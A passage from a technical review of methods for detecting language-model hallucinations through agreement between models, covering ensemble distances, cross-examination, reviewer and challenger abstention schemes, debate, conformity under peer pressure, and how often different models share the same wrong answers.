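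The gap can also be negative, so it is not a true divergence. If the target answers "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" otherwise, the average similarity between two of its answers is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A second model that always answers "Canberra" has an average similarity of 0.60 to the target, so the gap is −0.08. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, a proper distance between the two distributions, adds the second model's self-similarity and subtracts the cross-similarity twice, which gives 0.52 + 1 − 1.20 = 0.32. A gap of zero therefore does not show that two models have the same distribution of answers.

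Hamidieh and colleagues want an ensemble whose members differ substantially but have similar accuracy, so that weighting them equally is reasonable. They used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The gains were smaller when they replaced the other models with copies of the target that had random noise added to their parameters.

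### Results with equal numbers of answers

For each prompt, the main experiment compared ten answers from the target model with two from each of the five models, so both methods used ten. It covered seven question-answering datasets, school mathematics, German-to-English translation, and summarization, with 100 prompts from each. Llama-3-70B graded the answers, and a manual check of 100 grades found less than 6% disagreement.

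The table gives averages over the five target models for nine of the tasks. "Self" ranks answers by self-distance and "cross" by cross-distance. The last four columns show the percentage of correct answers when the system answers 90% or 80% of the questions.

| Task | AUROC, self | AUROC, cross | 90%, self | 90%, cross | 80%, self | 80%, cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.582 | 0.733 | 64.9 | 66.9 | 66.2 | 69.2 |
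| CoQA | 0.659 | 0.800 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 96.5 | 97.8 |
| Translation | 0.742 | 0.867 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 97.2 | 98.5 |
| Natural Questions | 0.676 | 0.727 | 53.8 | 53.1 | 57.2 | 57.5 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.817 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 69.0 | 70.2 |
| AmbigQA | 0.716 | 0.753 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 59.5 | 60.2 |
| GSM8K | 0.617 | 0.651 | 54.0 | 53.3 | 54.8 | 54.2 |
| QASPER | 0.610 | 0.642 | 38.0 | 39.1 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
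| TruthfulQA | 0.533 | 0.557 | 74.4 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 73.0 |

The cross-distance had the higher average AUROC on every task, including summarization, where the average rose from 0.603 to 0.707. The largest gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The gain on CoQA, a set of conversations about a passage, was 0.14.

Accuracy at fixed coverage improved much less. At 90% coverage, the cross-distance did slightly worse than the self-distance on Natural Questions, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and translation, and tied with it on CoQA and TriviaQA. At 80%, it still did worse on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Most of these differences are tiny. With 100 questions and five targets, 90% coverage leaves 450 answers, so a difference of 0.7 points is about three answers. The 2-point drop on TruthfulQA at 80% coverage is about eight answers out of 400.

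The cross-distance helps more when the system answers fewer questions. It lowered the average error over the risk-coverage curve on all ten tasks, for example from 0.304 to 0.206 on HotpotQA. A system that answers 90% of questions abstains only on the most uncertain tenth, where self-consistency already identifies many errors. If it answers only the questions it is most certain about, it needs to find the confident errors among them.

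Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two commercial models on SimpleQA. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An AUROC of 0.58 is still poor, and neither model is current.

Sampling more answers from the target model did not close the gap. In a further test on TriviaQA, self-distance computed from 20 answers had an average AUROC of 0.77, while cross-distance computed from one answer from each of five models had 0.89. Running five models took longer on one graphics processor (392 seconds, compared with 244 for ten samples from one model) because the processor had to load each model in turn.

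With Mistral as the target, the cross-distance had the highest average AUROC over eight tasks, 0.718 against 0.639 for the best competing score. But on four of the tasks, at least one competing score did better. On GSM8K, SelfCheckGPT reached 0.77 and the cross-distance only 0.61.

The effect also depends on the target. For Llama on GSM8K, using the cross-distance lowered the AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. Llama was the most accurate of the five models on that task, so the other models' mistakes probably made some of its correct answers look doubtful. On TriviaQA, the cross-distance beat the self-distance when models of 7 to 9 billion parameters checked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so a larger target does not necessarily have this problem.

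### When disagreement is informative

Hamidieh and colleagues found that the gap score was more useful when models knew similar things, although one might expect a second opinion to help most when they know different things. They compared the score's AUROC on each dataset with two measures of how the models' correct answers overlap.

The first measure, J, is the number of questions both models in a pair get right divided by the number at least one gets right, averaged over all pairs. The second, G, is the share of questions that at least one model gets right, minus the accuracy of the best model. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If they get the same 60 right, J is 1 and G is 0. If only 30 of the questions they get right are the same, 90 questions have at least one right answer, so J is 30/90, or 0.33, and G is 0.90 − 0.60, or 0.30.

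The gap's AUROC correlated with J at 0.72 and with G at −0.72. When G is large, one model is often right where the others are wrong, so the models disagree even when many of the answers are correct. The score works best when models agree on what they get right and make different mistakes. Summarization is the opposite case, because few summaries were marked correct and models can write many different valid ones.

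The correlation may partly reflect accuracy. If two models each have accuracy a and their successes are independent, J is a/(2 − a). J is then 0.90 when both models are right 95% of the time and 0.11 when both are right 20% of the time, so it rises with accuracy even when the models are unrelated. All five models scored above 90% on CoQA and translation, which have the highest J. With only about ten datasets, the correlation cannot show whether high J comes from shared knowledge or easy questions.

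J also describes only the correct answers. Two models with a high J could still make identical mistakes, which the gap would miss.

### The dispute over consistent answers

Hamidieh and colleagues argue that the two-stage rule, which accepts the most consistent answers unchecked, skips the questions where a verifier is most informative. They pooled their datasets and divided the answers into thirds by self-distance. In the most consistent third, wrong answers had clearly larger gaps than right ones, and this was also true of the most consistent 5% of answers. The difference shrank as self-distance rose.

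Part of this pattern follows from the formula. The cross-distance cannot exceed 1 when similarities are between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 minus the self-distance. A model whose ten guesses are all different has a self-distance of 0.9, so its gap is at most 0.1 however strongly the other models disagree. This limit may also explain why the gap alone had an average AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.60 on several tasks, including TriviaQA and AmbigQA. Xue and colleagues' rule uses the cross-distance, whose maximum does not depend on the self-distance. The finding still shows that disagreement between models can reveal errors when a model's answers are consistent, but it exaggerates how much less useful disagreement is when they vary.

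A verifier can also be best at separating right answers from wrong ones in one group but find more errors per call in another. Suppose 500 answers are highly consistent and 25 of them are wrong, while another 200 are moderately consistent and 80 of them are wrong. If the verifier disagrees with 80% of the errors in the first group and 60% of those in the second, it finds 20 errors in 500 calls in the first and 48 errors in 200 calls in the second, which is six times as many errors per call.

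The required accuracy can reverse this choice. The consistent group is 95% accurate before verification, so a service that needs 99% could not accept its answers unverified. Removing the 20 exposed errors would raise accuracy to about 99%, provided the verifier rejected few right answers. The two-stage rule could do the same with a lower threshold of zero, because it would then accept no answer without calling the verifier, so the dispute is about where to set that threshold.

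An experiment could settle which answers to verify first by collecting verifier answers for every question in advance, then simulating three policies with the same number of calls. One policy would verify moderately consistent answers, another would start with the most consistent ones, and a third would choose at random. Each would set its thresholds on separate labelled questions. The experiment would compare error rates at the same coverage and count the errors caught and correct answers lost at each level of self-distance. If verifying the most consistent answers first gave fewer errors at the same coverage and number of calls, Hamidieh and colleagues' objection would hold in practice. The best policy may depend on how many calls are allowed, so the experiment should test several limits.

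### Keeping the range of probabilities

Another approach keeps the range of the models' probabilities instead of combining them into one score. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, record the lowest and highest probability that an ensemble's members give each answer. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every alternative. Otherwise it returns all the answers that this comparison does not rule out.

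Suppose five models assign "Canberra" probabilities between 0.70 and 0.90, and "Sydney" probabilities between 0.05 and 0.25. The system answers "Canberra" because its lowest probability, 0.70, is greater than the highest for "Sydney", 0.25. If a sixth model assigns 0.40 to "Canberra" and 0.50 to "Sydney", the ranges overlap and the system returns both. The rule has no threshold to set, but the number of models has a similar effect, because adding a model can widen the ranges but never narrow them.

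The ensemble consisted of five adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of one fixed model. With Gemma-2-9B as that model, the lower probability detected errors with an AUROC of 0.844 on CoQA and 0.833 on TriviaQA without passages. The entropy of the same five adapters' average prediction scored 0.806 and 0.777. On three other tests, the two measures' AUROCs differed by at most 0.004, so keeping the range instead of averaging improves detection only sometimes.

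Under this rule, the Gemma system committed to an answer on 47.6% of CoQA questions with the original passage, but on only 3.6% when Manchingal and colleagues substituted a wrong one. This is useful for a system that answers from documents, although an unrelated passage is easier to recognise than a plausible falsehood. The method requires training data for the adapters and access to the model's weights. All five adapters share one underlying model, so they may all repeat its errors.

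### The error that an ensemble cannot reveal

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how much of a model's error appears as disagreement within an ensemble. It studies next-token prediction on ordinary text and does not test hallucination detection.

A model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Some loss, E, would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. Let L̄ be the average loss of the ensemble's members and L_pool the loss of their combined prediction. The average error above E then splits into two parts:

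L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_pool) + (L_pool − E)

Comparing the members' predictions reveals the uncertainty that comes from differences between them, but not the variation within each member, which remains after the predictions are combined.

Suppose the next token is certain, so E is zero. If one model gives it a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, their average loss is 0.916 nats. The combined prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, so the visible part is the difference, 0.223, and the invisible part is 0.693. If both models give the token 0.2, the loss is 1.609 nats and all of it is invisible.

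The main measure in the study combines predictions by averaging the logarithms of the members' probabilities and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to 1, which also gives 0.5 in this example. The visible part is then the average divergence of the combined prediction from each member. Collaborative Entropy reverses the order and uses the divergence of each member from the average. The two orders give similar values when the members' predictions are close, and both measures of disagreement fell at similar rates as model size increased.

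The table shows the smallest and largest models from three public families. Members of each ensemble differ only in the random choices made during training. The figures include a correction for the number of members. The shares are calculated by assuming that E equals the lowest loss of any model tested on the same text.

| Family and size | Disagreement (nats per byte) | Visible share of error |
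|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million | 0.047 | 8.1% |
| Pythia, 405 million | 0.030 | 11.7% |
| DataDecide (Dolma), 191 million | 0.027 | 9.5% |
| DataDecide (Dolma), 1.28 billion | 0.020 | 11.6% |
| Delphi, 447 million | 0.031 | 9.3% |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | 0.016 | 14.4% |

Larger models disagree less, but the invisible error shrinks faster, so the visible share of the error grows. Disagreement falls roughly in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters. Across the public families, γ was between 0.118 and 0.200, so a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by 24% to 37%. The exponents for the invisible error were between 0.240 and 0.326, so the same increase reduces it by 42% to 53%.

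These trends would put the visible share at 17% to 33% for public models with a trillion parameters, or 10% to 42% across the plausible values of E. That is a long extrapolation, but even its upper end leaves more than half of the error invisible. The share rises with size only if E is well above zero. If E were zero, the share would fall with size in all the public families tested.

In a separate analysis, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model's prediction as a stand-in for the true distribution and measured each ensemble against it. The visible share again rose overall with size in all five families. In the largest public models tested this way, disagreement predicted where the error was large better than a single model's entropy did. For the Qwen pair, disagreement explained 54% of the variation in error between contexts, and entropy explained 10%. For the small character-level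 models that the researchers trained themselves, entropy was the better predictor at every size.

Members lose much of their diversity when they share part of their training. The researchers trained one model up to a certain point, made copies, and gave each copy the remaining data in a different order. If f is the shared fraction of training, the share of disagreement lost, compared with separately trained models, was about

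0.857 × f^0.445

Sharing the first half of training removes about 63% of the disagreement, and extrapolating the formula to the first 90% predicts a reduction of about 82%. Training only adapters on a copy of the model from late in training reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four, compared with training all the weights. Such low disagreement is a serious concern for Manchingal and colleagues' five adapters, and it fits Hamidieh and colleagues' finding that noisy copies of the target helped less than models from other developers.

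When the researchers rewarded disagreement during training, the ensemble members disagreed more at every model size, but each member also became less accurate. The extra error largely cancelled the benefit of combining their predictions.

The visible share is not the share of hallucinations that an ensemble would catch. Much next-token disagreement may be about wording, which clustering answers is meant to filter out. The perfect predictor in this theory also reproduces text as people write it, including their misconceptions. A model could match that predictor, with no visible or invisible error, and still give a false answer that many people believe.

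## Models that question and challenge each other's answers

Comparing answers can show that two models disagree, but not which one is wrong. Some researchers therefore want the verifier to examine reasons as well as answers. Questioning a model about why its claim is true may reveal a contradiction or a faulty step, even if the verifier would initially have given the same answer.

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. A second model asked it who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, and whether Hera has any connection with marriage. The first model answered that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus and that Hera is a goddess of marriage. The second model concluded that the original claim was false.

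### Cross-examination

Cohen and colleagues based this method on courtroom cross-examination. An examiner model receives a claim from the target model, called the examinee, and writes questions to test the claim. After reading the examinee's answers, the examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five turns. It then judges the claim "correct" or "incorrect". The program treats any other verdict, which occurred in 9% to 15% of cases, as a rejection.

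The examiner and examinee can be the same model with different prompts, so cross-examination does not need a second source of knowledge. It tests whether a claim fits the examinee's answers to related questions, whereas self-consistency tests only whether the examinee repeats the claim.

The 2023 results were strong for their time. When GPT-3 examined its own answers to trivia questions, a majority vote of three examinations caught 72.1% of the false claims, and 83.1% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking GPT-3 whether it was sure caught 19.8% of the false claims, with similar precision.

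Cohen and colleagues credit the follow-up questions with much of the benefit. On Natural Questions, F1 was 78.0 for the full method and 68.3 without follow-ups. But a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5, so most of the drop may come from removing the majority vote. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, ChatGPT's F1 as an examiner of LLaMA-7B was 82.5. LLaMA answered only 24.9% of these questions correctly, so rejecting every claim would have given an F1 of about 86.

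Cross-examination fails when the examinee's errors support each other. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. When asked again, it repeated that there are eight and said that three edges meet at each, which describes a cube. In a sample of 96 examinations, when the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one wrong supporting answer about 80% of the time.

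### Comments from other models

*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proposes two ways for other models to influence the decision to abstain. In COOPERATE, they comment on the target model's answer, while in COMPETE they try to persuade it to abandon that answer.

In COOPERATE, three reviewers each comment on whether the target's proposed answer is correct, and a judge model reads the comments and labels the answer true or false. The system abstains if the label is false. The reviewers can be other models, or the target can play all three. When it does, it first writes a passage of factual, commonsense or mathematical knowledge about the question, then reviews its answer with that passage in the prompt.

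A reviewer can be useful without knowing the right answer. One question asked what a company owed for utilities on 30 June. It had not paid a $6,000 bill for the month to 15 June, and half of its $8,000 bill for the next month had accrued, so it owed $10,000. The target model answered $7,000. Two reviewers rejected this and answered $6,000. The judge abstained, which was right because both answers were wrong.

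Reviewers can also reject a right answer. In one case, the target correctly answered that Chino kills Tony in the film *West Side Story*. One reviewer agreed, but two named Bernardo, and the judge labelled the answer false. On MMLU, the judge followed the majority of the comments 84.2% of the time. Feng and colleagues examined ten of the exceptions and found that the minority comment contained new information in eight.

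### Trying to change the target's answer

COMPETE tests whether the target keeps its answer after reading a passage that supports a different one. For a multiple-choice question, the program picks an option the target did not choose, and another model writes a passage supporting it. The target then answers again with this passage in the prompt and an instruction to ignore irrelevant or wrong information. The program does this for three alternatives, and the system abstains if the target changes its answer for most of them.

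Like COMPETE, iterative prompting measures how an answer changes when text is added to the prompt, but it adds the target model's own earlier answers. COMPETE adds answers that the target might never have produced, so it could expose an error that the target repeats in every sample.

However, a target's rejection of an absurd alternative is poor evidence that its original answer is right. One target said that a day on the Moon lasts 24 hours, and it kept that answer after reading an argument that the day lasts 18 years. The right answer was 29 Earth days.

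Feng and colleagues tested both methods on Mistral-7B, Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT, using four sets of questions on general knowledge, linked facts, common sense and propaganda techniques. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, one of their methods had the highest reliable accuracy, which is the share of answered questions that are right. They also report a gain of up to 19.3% over the strongest of 11 existing methods in abstain accuracy, the share of questions on which the system either gives a right answer or withholds a wrong one.

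Reliable accuracy favours systems that rarely answer. The table converts the published rates for ChatGPT on MMLU into approximate counts per 1,000 questions. The self-consistency method samples five answers and abstains if too few agree.

| Method | Right, answered | Wrong, answered | Right, withheld | Wrong, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 610 | 187 | 71 | 132 |
| COOPERATE (target reviews itself) | 538 | 102 | 172 | 188 |
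| COMPETE | 324 | 18 | 380 | 278 |

COMPETE is right on 94.7% of the questions it answers, but it withholds more right answers than it gives. If a right answer earns 1 point, COMPETE scores higher than COOPERATE only when a wrong answer loses more than about 2.5 points. Self-consistency scores highest of the three when the penalty is below about 0.85 points. These comparisons use one setting for each method, and self-consistency would also have made fewer errors with a stricter threshold. A fairer test would compare the methods when they answer the same share of questions.

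When the target model reviews itself, COOPERATE makes eight model calls per question, compared with six for self-consistency. With three alternatives, COMPETE makes seven calls: one for the initial answer, three for passages and three for new answers. Feng and colleagues argue that small models can review a much larger target's answers, which would limit the extra computation. Their methods also need no labelled questions, unlike fine-tuning a model to abstain. When they applied the fine-tuning approach to other subjects or models, its abstain accuracy fell by as much as 33.8%.

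### Scoring the reasons behind a vote

DiscoUQ, which Jiang (2026), in *DISCOUQ*, introduced, measures how models disagree as well as how many do. Five copies of Qwen3.5-27B answer each question independently, with prompts that give them roles such as devil's advocate or systematic verifier. The system takes the majority answer. If the vote is not unanimous, the model reads all five explanations and scores six features:

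- how far the two sides rely on the same evidence
- how much new information the minority adds
- how strong the minority's argument is
- how confident the majority's wording is
- how complex the reasoning is
- whether the two sides part early, midway or only at the conclusion

A logistic regression, trained on labelled questions, combines these features with the vote share to estimate the probability that the majority is right, so two 3–2 votes can get different scores. On closely divided StrategyQA questions, the majority was right 60.3% of the time when the explanations shared most of their evidence and diverged only at the end (116 questions), compared with 25% when they shared little evidence (only eight questions).

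The table compares DiscoUQ with the vote count and with a single call to a model that reads all five responses and then gives its own answer and confidence. It shows AUROCs on 2,750 questions from four datasets. The last column is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Score | StrategyQA | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | Average | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
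| Vote count | 0.647 | 0.841 | 0.798 | 0.796 | 0.770 | 0.084 |
| Model reading all responses | 0.670 | 0.822 | 0.805 | 0.868 | 0.791 | 0.098 |
| DiscoUQ | 0.706 | 0.870 | 0.867 | 0.766 | 0.802 | 0.036 |

Using the reasons raised the AUROC by an average of 0.02 to 0.03 over counting votes. DiscoUQ did worse than the vote count on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions where 96% of the answers were right, leaving few errors to learn from. DiscoUQ's calibration error was low, but it learned from labelled questions, an advantage the other two scores lacked. The learned weights seem to transfer, since training on three datasets and testing on the fourth gave the same average AUROC.

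The reasons may be more useful for improving the answer than for scoring it. On MMLU, DiscoUQ could answer 65.6% of questions at 95% accuracy, compared with 40.4% for the vote count. The model that read all the responses could answer 91.2%, despite its lower AUROC, because it could replace a wrong majority answer with a right one.

DiscoUQ needed one extra call for each of the 1,624 questions with a split vote. On the 41% with a unanimous vote, it separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.59 on StrategyQA. Replacing two of the five copies with Llama-3.1-8B raised its AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.867 to 0.904 but lowered it on StrategyQA from 0.706 to 0.687.

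### Whether discussion corrects errors or spreads them

Unlike the reviewers in COOPERATE and the copies in DiscoUQ, models in a debate read each other's responses and then answer again. This lets each model correct its mistakes, but it may also copy mistakes from another model.

Measuring the effect of debate requires a control, because models change their answers even without seeing other answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. On questions where the copies disagreed, 37% of individual answers changed when the prompt only asked them to reconsider.

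Their results partly counter the criticism that debate makes models conform. After the copies read each other's reasoning, 40.4% of wrong answers changed to the right one where at least one other copy had it, while 32.1% of right answers changed to a wrong one that another copy had given. These figures adjust for how many other copies supported the original answer. But majority-vote accuracy was 77.35% both after debate and after reconsideration alone, and debate used 57% more tokens.

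In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found that debate among three copies of the same model raised accuracy slightly but increased unanimous wrong answers more. Accuracy rose over an initial vote by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, and by an inconclusive 0.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of questions that the copies got unanimously wrong was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher when they debated than when they reconsidered alone. After twelve rounds, three debaters provided about as much independent evidence as one.

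In these debates, reasoning had more influence than bare answers. When Qwen read another copy's reasoning without its final answer, its log-odds moved towards that answer by 1.31, compared with 0.59 when it read the answer alone. This supports the view that reasoning contains information beyond the answer, but persuasive reasoning can also be wrong.

The reasons a model writes after changing its answer may add little evidence. Batra and colleagues forced Qwen to answer after it had read the other responses but before it wrote any reasoning. In 65.4% of the cases where debate changed its answer, Qwen already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22.3% when it reconsidered alone. A judge that treats the later explanation as new evidence may therefore count the same argument twice.

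The main danger of debate for abstention is that it removes disagreement that would have served as a warning. A system can avoid this by collecting independent answers and computing its uncertainty score before the debate starts.

### Whether giving up an answer shows ignorance

COMPETE assumes that a model is more likely to abandon an answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) provide a way to test this in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. They told each of 23 open models that four others unanimously disagreed with its answer. The others' answer was wrong when the model was right, and right when the model was wrong.

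The table shows how often the models changed their answers. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the AUROC of a detector that treats every change as a sign of error.

| Dataset | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25.1% | 59.6% | 0.67 |
| GPQA | 58.9% | 70.0% | 0.56 |
| SimpleQA | 82.2% | 94.3% | 0.56 |

A change of answer is therefore some evidence of error on MMLU, but very little on the other two. This is only a rough test of COMPETE, which uses longer passages and combines three challenges. The test also favors COMPETE, because at most one of COMPETE's alternatives is the right answer. The weak result on SimpleQA is a particular concern because systems most need to detect hallucinations on short factual questions.

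Weaker pressure may be more informative. On MMLU, a single wrong peer reversed 11.2% of right answers, while a unanimous group of four reversed 22.8%. The group reversed 14.7% of the right answers that the model had kept against one wrong peer, compared with 73.4% of those it had changed. Hussain and Nielbo take keeping the answer as evidence that the model knew it instead of guessing, which supports COMPETE's basic idea. But on GPQA, the group of four reversed about a third of the answers that the model had kept against one peer.

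A model that gives in may still have the relevant knowledge. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal states of four models and found that those that yielded to a majority still represented the premise of their original answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that a model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model shared it, which is the situation COMPETE creates.

Telling models to stand firm can preserve right answers, but it can also make models reject useful corrections. Hussain and Nielbo found that the strongest published prompt for this purpose preserved 7.9 percentage points more right answers on MMLU but accepted 15.3 points fewer useful corrections. Asking the model to reason through the question before committing to an answer worked better on mathematics and physical science, where it preserved 7.2 points more right answers and accepted 9.6 points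 more corrections. It had no clear benefit on subjects that depend on recall, where a model cannot work out the answer for itself.

### Critics that share the mistake

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, asked GPT-4.5, Gemini Pro 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 who the bell ringer of Notre Dame is, a TruthfulQA question with no definite answer. All three named Quasimodo, a character in a Victor Hugo novel. Although the models come from different developers, each would probably have approved the others' answer.

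Hao and colleagues measured how much a debate between models depends on whether a model's peers have the right answer. Of the wrong answers that remained after reconsideration, 49.2% came from cases where the models disagreed but no peer had the right answer. In a separate test with constructed peer answers, accuracy was 5.6% when all four peers were wrong, 14.0% when one was right, 61.2% when two were, and 89.2% when three were.

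Supporters of debate can reply that a group's confidence may reveal a shared mistake even when all its models give the same answer. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran debates among Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, and asked each model to assign a probability to every option. The models ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer for 23.9% of the questions on which they initially disagreed. In total, 586 of the 4,020 unanimous answers (14.6%) were wrong.

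Wang and colleagues then tested a rule that abstains when the models' average probability for their top answer is below 95%. It withheld 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and 26.8% of the right ones, which would reduce the error rate among the remaining unanimous answers to about 4.6%. A more elaborate calibrated rule withheld 81.9% of the wrong answers and 31.9% of the right ones. Discussion has a small advantage over voting in these studies, but a system that uses discussion can still abstain on many of the false agreements it produces.

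## Whether agreement between models shows that an answer is right

Cross-model checks depend on models making different mistakes, and researchers disagree about how often they do. In some direct tests, adding a second model improved error detection. Other studies have found that models from different developers often choose the same wrong answer, and their agreement then makes a false answer look confirmed.

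### A formula for false agreement

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study a simple case in which two models separately judge whether a claim is true. False agreement is the event that both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate of false agreement is

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

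Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. It is zero if the errors are independent and rises as the models err on more of the same claims. The product p₁p₂ is how often both models would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second term adds the shared errors due to correlation. False agreement cannot exceed the lower of the two error rates, because it requires both models to be wrong.

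The same formula applies to ordinary error rates on yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match. The table shows the results for models with error rates of 10% and 5%.

| Error correlation | Both models wrong | Share of the better model's errors exposed | Error rate when the models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% | 2.7% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 0% | 5.3% |

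In the last row, abstaining whenever the models disagree is slightly worse than using the better model alone, which has a 5% error rate. The weaker model makes all of the better model's errors plus some of its own, so abstaining removes only answers that the better model got right.

More accurate models can have fewer false agreements even if their errors are more correlated. Suppose the error rates of two models fall from 20% to 10% while their error correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The rate of false agreement then falls from 8.8% to 5.5%. But the share of each model's errors that the other also makes rises from 44% to 55%, so each is less useful for checking the other.

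If a question has many possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. They falsely agree only if they choose the same wrong answer.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer, using two sets of multiple-choice results. One, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, from Stanford's HELM benchmark, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong options, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

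When two models were both wrong, more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. In the regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies match on 60% of their joint errors. This rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, while coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. Company had a larger effect on Hugging Face, where it added 7 points, a shared base architecture added 8, and the same increase in accuracy added 5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as models improve, and that instruction tuning strengthens this trend.

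These findings seem to conflict with those of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, whose ensembles revealed a growing share of their error as models became larger. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested how separately trained copies of one model predicted ordinary text, while Kim and colleagues compared the wrong answers of models from many developers.

Some apparent agreement on wrong answers comes from faulty tests. If the answer key is wrong, models that all find the right answer seem to share a mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of these cases, the key was wrong or more than one option was right.

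But such near-unanimous cases were rare. All 37 models were wrong on 160 questions, but on most of these they did not all choose the same option. Still, every pair of models gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

Models' errors also correlate on questions that aren't multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate numerical quantities. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, and the correlation between pairs of models' errors was about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme questions. The study flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error on each question by only 5.3%.

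Ding tested whether confident errors also recur across models from different developers. The main study contains 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1 to questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition. On GPQA, 28% to 50% of the two smaller models' highly consistent answers were wrong, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 48% of the largest model's.

A smaller follow-up compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. The table shows how often both models in each pair were wrong, and how often they chose the same option when both were wrong. The expected rate of agreement accounts for each model's tendency to choose particular options.

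| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected rate of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The difference was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Both developers' models usually repeated the shared wrong answers when asked again, so a self-consistency check would have missed many of them too. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions, and between 21% and 45% of the agreed answers were wrong. The questions are hard, and a few may have faulty answer keys, but agreement was not enough to make an answer reliable.

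### When every model fails

Adding verifiers cannot help on questions that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers. On MATH-500, all 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Any system that chooses one of these models' answers can therefore be right on at most 94.8% of those problems.

The models' error rates and pairwise correlations are not enough to determine how often they all fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter. All three might be right on one quarter of the questions, with a different pair wrong on each of the other quarters, so that they never all fail together. But with the same error rates and correlations, all three might instead be wrong on one quarter, with a different model wrong alone on each of the others.

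Pairwise correlations underestimated how often all the models fail together. A standard statistical model fitted to these correlations predicted that all 67 language models would fail on 2.1% of the MATH-500 problems, about two fifths of the observed rate. Allowing a separate correlation for every pair raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The predicted and observed rates matched for two models, but the gap between them grew as Chen added more. Because all 67 models failed together on only 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

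Chen attributes this to some problems being hard for all the models. Suppose every model fails on the same 5% of questions, and on the rest each one errs independently 15% of the time. Two models would both fail on 7.1% of all questions, and three would all fail on 5.3%. Adding more models can't bring this rate below 5%.

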